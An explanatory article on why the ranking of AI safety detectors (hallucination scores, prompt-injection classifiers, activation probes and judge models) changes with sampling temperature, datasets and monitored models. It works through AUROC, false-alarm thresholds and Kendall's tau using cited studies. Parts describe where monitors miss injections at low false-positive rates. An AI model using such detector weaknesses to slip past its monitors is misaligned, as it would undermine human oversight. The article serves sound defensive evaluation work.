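# Why the ranking of AI safety detectors changes with decoding settings, prompts, datasets and model versions

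## Detectors, their scores and how they are ranked

A detector is any method that scores a language model's input, output or internal state for a property that bears on safety, such as whether an answer is false or whether a user wants help with an attack. Developers usually run several detectors on a test and deploy the one that ranks first, but the ranking can depend heavily on the test. PIGuard, for example, screens for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text an AI agent will process). In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), it ranks first of fifteen detectors on one benchmark, where it catches 95% of attacks, and thirteenth on another, where it catches 2%, both at a 1% false-alarm rate.

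Developers use detectors because training alone does not make models reliable. Models still give false answers in fluent prose, and users still find ways around the refusals that developers train into them. A detector's score lets the developer act on an individual case by withholding the answer, sending it to a person or a stronger model, blocking the request, or dropping a poisoned web page before the agent processes it. A detector that runs on a deployed model and raises alarms is a monitor, and the model whose text or internals it scores is the monitored model. A missed prompt injection may let an attacker move a user's money, while a false alarm on an ordinary bank record stops the user's task needlessly. Detection is especially hard in cybersecurity because, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, requests for help with an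 attack look much like requests from people defending a system.

### Kinds of detector

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The cheapest detectors of false answers use only those probabilities. They belong to a larger family of uncertainty scores, numbers meant to rise when a model is less sure of its answer. Perplexity is a standard example, and Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) give the formula in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*:

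perplexity = exp( −(1/L) · Σ log P(token l | prompt and earlier tokens) )

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and the sum runs over all of them. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a perplexity of 1.11. If one of them had a probability of 0.1 instead, the perplexity would be 1.92. An answer that the model could phrase in many ways gets a high perplexity even when every phrasing is correct, because the model spreads probability over wordings as well as facts.

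Scores based on agreement between repeated samples are meant to get round this. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested one such score, semantic entropy, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method samples ten answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, with two answers sharing a group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy over groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in a group. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may answer KRAS G12C, which is right, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. If the ten answers split evenly between these two, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69; if all ten agree, it is zero. It is also zero when all ten repeat the same mistake, so the method misses errors that a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception from its training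 data.

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to answer multiple-choice questions and to give a probability from 0 to 100% with each answer. They graded the models by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103 and the worst 0.367. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. The same prompt therefore produced useful numbers from some models and badly misleading ones from others. However, the Brier score depends on the values of the stated probabilities, while sorting right answers from wrong ones depends only on their order. A model that overstates its confidence everywhere can still sort its answers well if it gives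 the wrong ones lower numbers than the right ones.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the monitored model's activations, the intermediate vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token. The simplest version multiplies each vector by learned weights and averages the results over the text. Since the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds little computation. Work by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now screen for cyber misuse in Gemini, Google's main model.

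Text classifiers use nothing from inside the monitored model. PIGuard, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned to label text as an injection or as harmless. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is another text classifier. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that is given a prompt instead of special training. Liu gave such a judge the user's request and one tool output (the text that a calendar, web page or database returns to an agent), and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The judges that Kramár and colleagues tested return a verdict without a score, so the developer can adjust only the prompt.

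None of these kinds of detector is always better than the rest, so a developer can't reliably choose by kind alone. In earlier work, probes on their own had trailed judge models, and developers often paired the two, with the judge as a more accurate second stage. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order. Its probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agent transcripts, while a text monitor using the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, with a limit of 5% on harmless transcripts flagged in validation. The probe differs from most earlier ones in design and in the amount of training data, so neither result refutes the other.

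Researchers also sort detectors by the access they need. Black-box detectors need only text, grey-box detectors also need token probabilities, and white-box detectors need internal states. Researchers apply these labels differently, however. For example, the well-known score P(True) is the probability a model gives to the reply "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. Kang and colleagues list it as black-box. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) class a score of the same design as grey-box in the benchmark *OpenHalDet*. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) call every method that uses probabilities white-box, including P(True). A claim such as "white-box methods do best" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

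### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector flags every item that scores above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of bad items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either. The detector's operating point is the pair of rates at the deployed threshold.

Most papers rank detectors by a number that involves no threshold at all. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

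AUROC = P(bad > harmless) + ½ · P(bad = harmless)

A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The medical review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* also describes it as the average true-positive rate over all possible false-positive rates. Most of those false-positive rates are too high for a usable monitor. Performance at a 60% false-positive rate counts as much towards AUROC as performance at 1%, even though nobody would deploy a detector that flags 60% of harmless requests.

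The two can differ widely. In an invented example, detectors X and Y score the same 10 bad items and 100 harmless ones.

| Items | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bad items | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 bad items | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 50 harmless items | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 45 harmless items | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 harmless items | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 0% | 60% |

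X scores every bad item above 95 of the 100 harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.95. But the other five harmless items score higher than all the bad ones. To keep false alarms to one per hundred harmless items, the developer must set X's threshold at 0.90 or above, where X catches nothing. Y has a much lower AUROC because four of the bad items get scores similar to those of harmless ones, but the other six score above every harmless item, so Y can catch those six without any false alarms. X is the better choice for a developer who can accept five false alarms per hundred harmless items, because it then catches all ten bad items.

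Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but detect few attacks at a low false-positive rate. When Liu gave Sheltron, a small injection classifier, the user's request as additional input, its AUROC on one benchmark rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 that detected none of 38 cases in which an injected instruction succeeded, at a threshold meant to keep false alarms under 5%.

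A false-positive rate as low as 1% matters because harmless items vastly outnumber bad ones in ordinary use. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 tool outputs, 10 of which carry an injection, and a detector has an 80% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It raises about 108 alarms, of which 8 are real. At a 10% false-positive rate, the 8 real alarms would be mixed with about 1,000 false ones.

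Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a task gives the detector ten independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability 5%, the chance of at least one is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per token, per message or per task. This accounts for part of the gap in Gao's result, because the AUROC of 0.92 is for single attempts, while each of the 38 cases covers up to ten attempts at the same task.

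Liu set each detector's 1% threshold on the same harmless items that the test used, which makes the detectors easy to compare but, as the paper acknowledges, overstates their performance. A deployed monitor needs its threshold set in advance. Gao did this, aiming for at most 10% false alarms on an agent benchmark, but two of the monitors produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test. By the formula that Gao uses, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold with 95% confidence that false alarms will stay under 5%, and at least 299 for a 1% limit. The guarantee holds only if deployment resembles the calibration data.

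### Comparing two orders

A detector order is the ranking of detectors by some performance measure in one test. Researchers commonly compare the orders from two tests using Kendall's τ, which is the share of all detector pairs that are in the same order in both tests minus the share that are in opposite orders.

Suppose one test ranks four detectors A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six pairs of detectors, two (A and B, C and D) are in opposite order in the two rankings and four are in the same order, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

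A more intuitive number is the share of pairs that change places. If there are no ties, the shares of agreeing and reversed pairs add up to one, and a line of algebra gives

share of reversed pairs = (1 − τ)/2

For the four detectors above, the share of swapped pairs is (1 − 0.33)/2, or one third, which matches the two pairs in six. Even a τ of 0.8 means that one pair in ten has swapped. A τ of zero means that half have, so a developer who uses the first test to predict which of two detectors is better in the second will do no better than chance.

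τ has a weakness for anyone who intends to deploy only the winner: it weighs all pairs alike. Take ten detectors and let the first drop to last while the other nine keep their order. Only 9 of the 45 pairs reverse and τ is a respectable 0.6, although the developer who trusted the first test now runs the worst detector of the ten. The harm in such a case is better expressed as regret, the distance by which the chosen detector falls short of the best one available. Regret can be tiny even when the order is a mess, if all the detectors perform about equally well.

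Some changes in rank are also sampling noise. A detector that catches 60 of 100 bad items has a standard error of about five percentage points on its true-positive rate, so a rival two points behind could easily score higher on a fresh sample from the same source. A true rank reversal occurs when test conditions change and a detector that was ahead falls behind by more than sampling error explains. Statistical tests can distinguish such reversals from noise.

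Readers of this literature often confuse a drop in every detector's performance with a change in the detectors' ranking. Suppose three detectors have AUROCs of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 on one dataset and 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 on a harder one. The ranking is the same on both (τ = 1), so a developer who chose the first detector still has the best of the three, but should expect many more misses. If the AUROCs on the harder dataset are instead 0.70, 0.75 and 0.60, the second detector overtakes the first, and the developer's choice is wrong for the new conditions. It would be wrong even if the detectors' average performance had stayed the same.

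The remaining finding is about how a single detector orders items, such as answers or requests, from least to most suspicious. That order may change when, for example, the prompt changes. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of a detector's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged, though a threshold left at its old value will now flag fewer items. The order can also change without changing AUROC, because some bad items can move down while others move up enough to compensate. Two detectors with the same AUROC therefore don't necessarily flag the same items. Agnimo and colleagues use Kendall's τ to compare the order of detectors across datasets and models, and Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similarly two detectors order the same answers.

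### What a test holds fixed

Li and colleagues complain that studies of hallucination detectors differ in the monitored model, the prompting method, the decoding strategy and other inference settings, so that nobody can compare the published numbers directly. Everything that a test holds fixed besides the detector is its configuration. It has six main parts:

- The monitored model, including the exact version. Two sizes of one model count as two models.
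- The dataset. Its harmless items deserve as much attention as its bad ones, because the false-positive rate depends on them alone.
- The prompts: the instructions and question format that the monitored model receives and, for judges and stated confidence, the wording of the detector's own question.
- The labelling rule, which decides what counts as a bad item. In one dataset that Agnimo and colleagues use, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the passage supplied to the model does not support it. Li and colleagues leave out answers in which the model declines to commit itself. Either choice changes which items a detector ought to flag.
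- The threshold, or the false-alarm limit that determines it, together with the unit in which the test counts alarms.
- The decoding settings, which govern how the monitored model turns probabilities into text. The chief one is temperature, a number that divides the model's raw token scores (its logits) before sampling; higher values make unlikely tokens more likely. For a detector such as semantic entropy, temperature can matter twice, since it can change both the answer under test and the spread of the extra samples from which the detector computes its score.

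## Sampling temperature and hallucination scores

Developers usually set the temperature low to get repeatable answers and high to get varied ones. The setting also affects how well hallucination detectors separate wrong answers from right ones. It affects some detectors much more than others, so a detector that ranks first at one temperature may rank much lower at another.

The softmax function turns a model's logits z into probabilities, and the temperature T divides each logit first:

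p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that a question has three possible answers, each a single token, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Probabilities of the three answers | Chance that two samples agree | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | >0.99, <0.01, <0.01 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
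| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.001 |

Temperature can affect a detector's result by changing the answers it is tested on. If the answer with logit 2 is the right one, the model is wrong 13% of the time at T = 0.5 and 49% of the time at T = 2, so the detector has a different set of errors to find. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B who voiced Gomez in a cartoon version of *The Addams Family*. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, the model consistently gave the correct answer, John Astin. With temperature sampling, it sometimes said Ted Cassidy.

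Temperature also affects the extra samples that some detectors compare. At T = 0.1, ten samples almost always agree, so semantic entropy is almost always zero, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. At T = 2, the samples differ even when one answer is clearly the most probable. At some temperature between these extremes, disagreement among the samples best indicates whether the model can answer correctly.

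Sampling temperature does not change a score computed from the unscaled logits of a fixed answer. In the example, the answer with logit 2 has an unscaled probability of 0.67 at every sampling temperature. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used this property to get a temperature-independent baseline. Cacioli fed each model the correct answer and one of the model's own wrong answers, token by token, and recorded the probabilities without sampling.

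A developer can also set the temperature for the answer under test separately from the temperature for the extra samples. In its main experiments, *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) generated the answer under test greedily and drew six further answers at T = 1.0 for the detectors that need samples. Changing the sampling temperature then changes those detectors' scores but not which answers are wrong.

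Temperature can change a detector's AUROC by changing the order in which it ranks answers. If a higher temperature made every answer look less certain by a similar amount, the order and the AUROC would stay the same. In an invented example, question A has two possible answers with logits 1 apart, and question B has a favourite answer with a logit 2 above each of five alternatives. At T = 1, the favourite answer has a probability of 0.73 for A and 0.60 for B, so B looks less certain. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.92, so A looks less certain. The chance that two samples agree also changes order, from 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B at T = 1 to 0.79 for A and 0.84 for B at T = 0.5. If the model is wrong only on B, a detector that uses either measure ranks the two questions correctly at T = 1 and incorrectly at T = 0.5.

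### Threshold or discrimination

Cacioli tested whether such reordering matters in practice, using ideas from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell signal from noise, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. Experimenters can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity by adjusting the rewards for correct reports and the penalties for false ones. Temperature seems similar in theory because it changes only how the logits are converted into probabilities, not the logits themselves. If the analogy held for every detector, a developer who changed the temperature would need new thresholds but could keep the old detector ranking.

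Before collecting data, Cacioli registered the prediction that AUROC would stay constant within a narrow margin between T = 0.1 and T = 1.0 while the criterion moved. The experiment used two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the Llama base model. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, which gave 168,000 answers. Each answer's score was the average log-probability of its tokens, which orders answers exactly as perplexity does.

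The criterion moved as predicted, but the prediction failed because AUROC also rose with temperature for every model on both question sets. From T = 0.1 to T = 2.0 it rose by 0.071 to 0.146, well above the margin for treating two values as equivalent, which was at most 0.016. Cacioli had also predicted that sensitivity would fall above T = 1.0, but on the trivia questions it kept rising for both instruction-tuned models.

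AUROC rose with temperature even though the model became less reliable. The base model answered 59.2% of the trivia questions correctly at T = 0.1 but only 33.6% at T = 2.0. Cacioli attributes the rise in AUROC to a wider spread of scores, which separated right and wrong answers more clearly. The extra errors may also have been easy to detect, because at a high temperature the model makes some mistakes when the sampler picks an unlikely token, and a score based on token probability can reflect that. Raising the temperature to improve a detector would leave the user worse off, because more of the model's answers would be wrong.

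One weakness of the study is its automatic labelling. In a human check of 1,200 labels, it had marked 30.1% of the correct answers as wrong, mostly because its lists of accepted answers were incomplete or the model was wordy. Cacioli argues that these errors are equally common at every temperature and so cannot produce the trend. That is plausible for incomplete lists but less certain for wordiness, since temperature can change how a model phrases an answer.

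The size of the effect also varied by model. On the trivia questions, AUROC rose about twice as much for Mistral (from 0.620 to 0.764) as for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (from 0.738 to 0.809). Given this difference, there is little reason to expect temperature to affect different scores equally on the same model.

### A reversal on Mistral-7B

Cacioli tested only one score, so he could not observe a change in the ranking of detectors. The evidence on ranking changes comes from papers that propose their own detector or set of scores. Most of them vary the temperature in a secondary experiment, often with only one monitored model or one dataset. Researchers have an interest in showing that their own method holds up, so a result in which it loses deserves more trust than one in which it wins.

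The clearest reversal appears in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a score based on ten sampled answers. It takes the monitored model's internal state vector at the end of each answer, puts the ten vectors in a matrix, computes the singular values, and divides these by their sum to get shares p. The score is the effective rank, exp(−Σ p log p), which is roughly the number of distinct directions among the vectors. Ten identical answers of "3%" gave an effective rank of 1.00. A mixture of "Vesta" and "the goddess vesta" gave 1.71, so the score responds to some differences in wording as well as in meaning.

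Wang and colleagues compared effective rank with five other scores on Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, at four temperatures. Eigenscore, like effective rank, measures spread among internal states. One of the two versions of semantic entropy also weights the answers by token probability. Length-normalised entropy averages token log-probabilities over the samples. P(False) is the reverse of P(True), so a high value means that the model assigns a high probability to its own answer being false. The values below are average AUROCs over four question-answering datasets.

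| Score | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.677 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy, weighted | 0.674 | 0.760 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy, counts only | 0.654 | 0.765 | 0.775 | 0.627 |
| Eigenscore | 0.646 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.626 |
| P(False) | 0.703 | 0.705 | 0.707 | 0.664 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.538 | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.575 |

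P(False) ranks first at T = 0.1, fifth at 0.5 and 1.0, and first again at 2.0. Its rank changes because the other scores' AUROCs change more with temperature than its own. Between T = 0.1 and T = 1.0, its AUROC changed by only 0.003, while each of the others gained about 0.10 or more. At T = 2.0 every AUROC fell, but P(False) fell by 0.04 and effective rank by 0.13. This fits the mechanism described above, because P(False) does not depend on how much the samples disagree.

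Kendall's τ between the rankings at T = 0.5 and T = 1.0 is 0.73, and the pairs that switch order have nearly equal scores. Between T = 0.1 and T = 0.5, τ is only 0.07 because nearly half of the 15 pairs switch order. The rankings at T = 0.1 and T = 2.0 are identical.

A developer who picked effective rank at T = 1.0 and then deployed the model at T = 0.1 would have an AUROC 0.027 below the best available at that temperature. One who picked P(False) at T = 0.1 and deployed at T = 1.0 would fall short by 0.070. On this model, then, testing at the moderate temperature of T = 1.0 was the safer way to choose a detector, even though the detector that scored best there was not the best at every temperature.

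Wang and colleagues report these averages without error bars, but P(False) trails the leading group by 0.06 to 0.07 at T = 1.0, which looks too large to be noise. Its lead at T = 0.1 is smaller, but it beat all five other scores on three of the four datasets. At T = 2.0 it came first on two datasets and only fourth and fifth on the others, so its top average there is largely due to a lead of almost 0.10 on Natural Questions. P(False) has a higher average than effective rank at both extremes, even though the paper's summary table shows effective rank with whichever of four choices of layers did best at each temperature.

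Taking more samples changed the ranking much less. Wang and colleagues ran the same six scores with 10, 15 and 20 samples on three models, all at T = 1.0. In all nine combinations, effective rank had the highest average AUROC, P(False) came fifth and length-normalised entropy came last. The scores in second to fourth place changed order, but they differed by only a few thousandths. Effective rank led by at most 0.004, so its nine first places are weak evidence that it is better than semantic entropy.

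### Differences between datasets and models

Moderate temperatures suited most scores on Mistral-7B, but the best temperature can also depend on the dataset. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested the Stacked detector, a classifier trained on labelled answers that uses features from both token probabilities and disagreement between samples. The paper averaged three variants of the detector and tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, AUROC peaked at 0.700 at T = 0.5 and fell to 0.461, below chance, at T = 1.2. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts, AUROC was 0.634 at T = 0.5 and peaked at 0.706 at T = 1.2.

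The HotpotQA result can be explained by how often the samples agreed. At the lower temperatures, all the samples had the same meaning for up to 89% of the questions, which left no disagreement to measure on those questions. At higher temperatures the share fell to 79%. This does not explain the AmbigQA result, because there the share was highest at the temperature where the detector did best. Pawar and colleagues point out that an ambiguous question can have several valid answers, so varied samples need not mean an error, and extra randomness may just add more of this harmless variation.

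With about 200 questions in each dataset, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The fall on AmbigQA is far larger than that, but the rise on HotpotQA is less than two standard errors and could be partly chance.

These figures show that a detector's score changes with temperature, but they only suggest that the ranking might change too. At T = 1.0, with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitored model, the Stacked variants averaged 0.55 on AmbigQA, while a simpler detector called CoCoA scored 0.67. CoCoA multiplies the model's uncertainty about its answer by the average difference in meaning between that answer and the samples. Stacked reached 0.700 at T = 0.5, which is higher than CoCoA's score at T = 1.0, but the temperature experiment did not include CoCoA, so it is unknown which would score higher at T = 0.5.

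Taparia and colleagues compared decoding methods instead of temperatures. They computed semantic entropy over five answers, which they generated in several ways. Their decoding uncertainty score uses repeated runs on the same prompt, while their input ambiguity score uses greedy answers to five paraphrases of the question. On trivia questions, decoding uncertainty predicted errors better for the 1B version of Gemma 3, but input ambiguity did better for the 12B and 27B versions. At 27B, the AUROC was 0.636 for decoding uncertainty and 0.761 for input ambiguity. The size of the monitored model causes this reversal, not the temperature. The paper reports no steady trend with size for either score.

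In the same study, decoding uncertainty predicted errors much better with sampling than with greedy decoding or beam search, which keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable complete one. This held for every model. For greedy decoding, however, the result is close to guaranteed because repeated runs give the same answer, so the entropy is zero for every question and the AUROC is 0.5.

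Sampling temperature can still change the order of detectors. For Llama 3 8B on the trivia questions, decoding uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.731 and input ambiguity 0.705. If the developer computed both from greedy answers only, decoding uncertainty would drop to about 0.5 and input ambiguity would rank higher. The developer could avoid this by drawing extra samples at a higher temperature than the answer the user sees, but generating them would take more compute.

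### Orders that held, and how far

Other papers report that temperature made little difference to their conclusions. Qiao and colleagues propose Lowest Span Confidence, which needs only one answer and its token probabilities. They average the token probabilities within each word, then average the results for each pair of neighbouring words, and use the lowest pair average as the answer's score. This is meant to detect a short doubtful phrase that perplexity would dilute over a long answer, without depending on a single odd token, as the common alternative of minimum token probability does.

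The test of Lowest Span Confidence used TriviaQA, three model families, temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, and three random seeds, which makes 27 settings with 512 answers in each. Its average AUROC was 0.780, compared with 0.763 for the best average over a fixed number of tokens and 0.744 for minimum token probability. The comparison is fair because all the detectors scored the same answers, but these are averages over all 27 settings, so another detector could still have scored higher at one of the temperatures. The detectors in this experiment also all use the token probabilities of a single answer. The experiment therefore has no bearing on the reversal on Mistral-7B, which was between scores that compare samples and one that does not.

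*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) concludes from one experiment that "the relative ordering of features is preserved" across sampling temperatures. The features are simple statistics, such as the sum, median and lower percentiles, of the next-token entropy at each step of an answer. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used each statistic by itself as an error detector for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on 500 mathematics problems. They ran three random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0.

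Their own results support this for the best detectors only. The ranges below are the lowest and highest AUROC over the three seeds.

| Score | T = 0.3 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, 10th percentile | 0.812–0.834 | 0.801–0.831 |
| Token entropy, 25th percentile | 0.795–0.820 | 0.783–0.808 |
| Token entropy, sum | 0.787–0.816 | 0.812–0.815 |
| Negative log-probability, sum | 0.769–0.787 | 0.798–0.813 |
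| Token entropy, median | 0.715–0.732 | 0.733–0.736 |
| Token entropy, standard deviation | 0.650–0.694 | 0.752–0.773 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.664–0.693 | 0.679–0.705 |
| Perplexity | 0.629–0.660 | 0.713–0.737 |

The top four scores at T = 0.3 are still broadly the top four at T = 1.0, although the gap between them and maximum token entropy (0.767–0.799 at T = 1.0) has almost closed. A developer who chose any of the four at one temperature would also have chosen well at the other.

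The order of the lower-ranked scores changed with temperature. Minimum token probability beat perplexity in every run at T = 0.3, and perplexity won in every run at T = 1.0. The standard deviation of token entropy overtook the median in the same way. The paper presents the table containing these reversals as evidence of stability. Perplexity and minimum token probability are both standard baselines in hallucination research, so a paper that compares a new method with only one of them could make the method look better or worse by its choice of temperature. The three seeds share the same 500 problems, so the ranges do not show how much the result would vary with other problems.

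The top four scores also don't rely on comparing samples, and the range from 0.3 to 1.0 excludes the extremes at which the order on Mistral-7B reversed, so the two findings are compatible. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro do, however, list temperature among the choices that can shift entropy without changing what the model can do, and they advise developers to retrain a deployed detector of this kind whenever the serving configuration changes.

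## Forty-six uncertainty estimators on four tasks and three models

The dataset and the monitored model can also change which detector ranks first. To measure this effect, Agnimo and colleagues computed 46 uncertainty scores on four datasets and three monitored models (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat). This gave 12 dataset-model pairs, each with roughly 2,000 answers. They ranked the scores by AUROC for each pair, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. They also resampled the answers 1,000 times to estimate sampling error, which was typically 0.01 to 0.03 for a single AUROC.

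The models are old because of one of the datasets, RAGTruth. Six language models wrote answers from supplied documents, and human annotators marked every passage that the documents contradicted or did not support. The labels apply only to those answers, so testing a newer model would require new answers and new annotation. Three of the six models were small and had open weights, which many of the scores require. Agnimo and colleagues recovered the token probabilities by feeding each recorded answer back into the model that wrote it. They used the same three models on the other datasets to keep the comparison fair.

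These models make many more mistakes than GPT-4, the strongest model in RAGTruth. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's answers in RAGTruth's question-answering part contained a hallucination, compared with 4.4% of GPT-4's. The estimators' rankings may not carry over to a model whose errors are rarer and perhaps of a different kind.

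### What counts as an error

The other three datasets come from HalluLens, a benchmark that tests whether a model can recall facts it should have learned from Wikipedia and whether it declines to answer questions about things that do not exist. A judge model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, supplied the labels for these datasets.

| Task | What counts as an error | Share of answers in error |
|---|---|---|
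| RAGTruth: summarise or answer from supplied text | At least one passage that the text contradicts or does not support | 57–67% |
| PreciseWikiQA: short factual questions | A wrong answer; refusals are left out | 86–93% |
| LongWiki: long factual answers | Too few supported claims, too many unsupported ones, or both | 74–89% |
| NonExistentRefusal: questions about invented things | Failing to say that the thing does not exist | 83–96% |

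A detector must identify something different in each task. On PreciseWikiQA it must tell whether the model has learned a fact, which disagreement between samples often reveals. On RAGTruth it must flag statements that the supplied text does not support, which can include true statements the model generates with high confidence. On NonExistentRefusal it must separate refusals from answers that accept the false premise.

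LongWiki's rule is the least intuitive. It counts an answer as an error if the harmonic mean of precision and recall is below 0.5. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that Wikipedia supports, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at one. If an answer makes ten claims and Wikipedia supports them all, its precision is 1 but its recall is only 0.31. The harmonic mean is then 0.476, so the answer counts as an error because it makes too few claims.

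The table below gives the AUROC of eight scores, averaged over the three models.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
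| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LUQ | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

LUQ measures how much ten sampled answers fail to support one another. It is the best of these eight on PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki but falls below chance on RAGTruth, where the samples tended to agree more when the recorded answer contained a hallucination. LUQ is calculated only from the samples, not from the answer being tested. That works if the question's difficulty determines whether the answer is wrong, but it can't show whether a particular answer went beyond its source.

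AttentionScore shows nearly the opposite pattern of results. It uses the weight each token gives itself in the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much each token draws on the others. It ties for first among these eight on RAGTruth and ranks second to last on PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki.

### How well the rankings transferred

The mean values of τ, with the corresponding shares of reversed pairs, were:

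| Comparison | Mean τ | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different datasets | 0.09–0.13 | 44–46% |
| LongWiki, different models | 0.71 | 15% |
| PreciseWikiQA, different models | 0.66 | 17% |
| RAGTruth, different models | 0.34 | 33% |
| NonExistentRefusal, different models | 0.30 | 35% |

Even with the same monitored model, a ranking from one dataset would therefore correctly predict which of two scores does better on another only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Rankings transferred much better between models on the same dataset, although on two of the four tasks about a third of the pairs of scores still switched order.

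Some of these reversals must be noise, since many of the 46 scores have nearly equal AUROCs. But noise affects both kinds of comparison, so it can't easily account for the gap between 0.1 and 0.7. It is harder to tell which feature of a dataset causes the change. When Agnimo and colleagues moved from RAGTruth to PreciseWikiQA, they changed the task, answer length, definition of an error and source of the labels all at once. The low τ shows that a ranking doesn't transfer when all four change together, but not how much each one contributes.

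Detector rankings also vary by dataset on other models. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested detectors on six question-answering datasets using two models of similar age, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. On Gemini's answers, minimum token probability did very well on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, but came near the bottom on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested newer models and also found that results depended on the task, though two scores based on agreement between samples did best overall. Their three datasets covered trivia, mathematics and programming. None tested whether an answer stays within a supplied text, the task on which agreement between samples did badly in the comparison of forty-six estimators.

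### When answer length is the best detector

On RAGTruth, the best uncertainty scores for Mistral-7B were maximum sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability, both with an AUROC of 0.76. On Llama-2-13B, their AUROCs fell to 0.63 and 0.58. The number of tokens in the answer was a better predictor for Llama than any of the 46 uncertainty scores, with an AUROC of 0.75. The best of the 46 was AttentionScore at 0.69, followed by a version of P(True) that counts how often the model replies "True". That version reached 0.67 on Llama but only 0.51 on Mistral.

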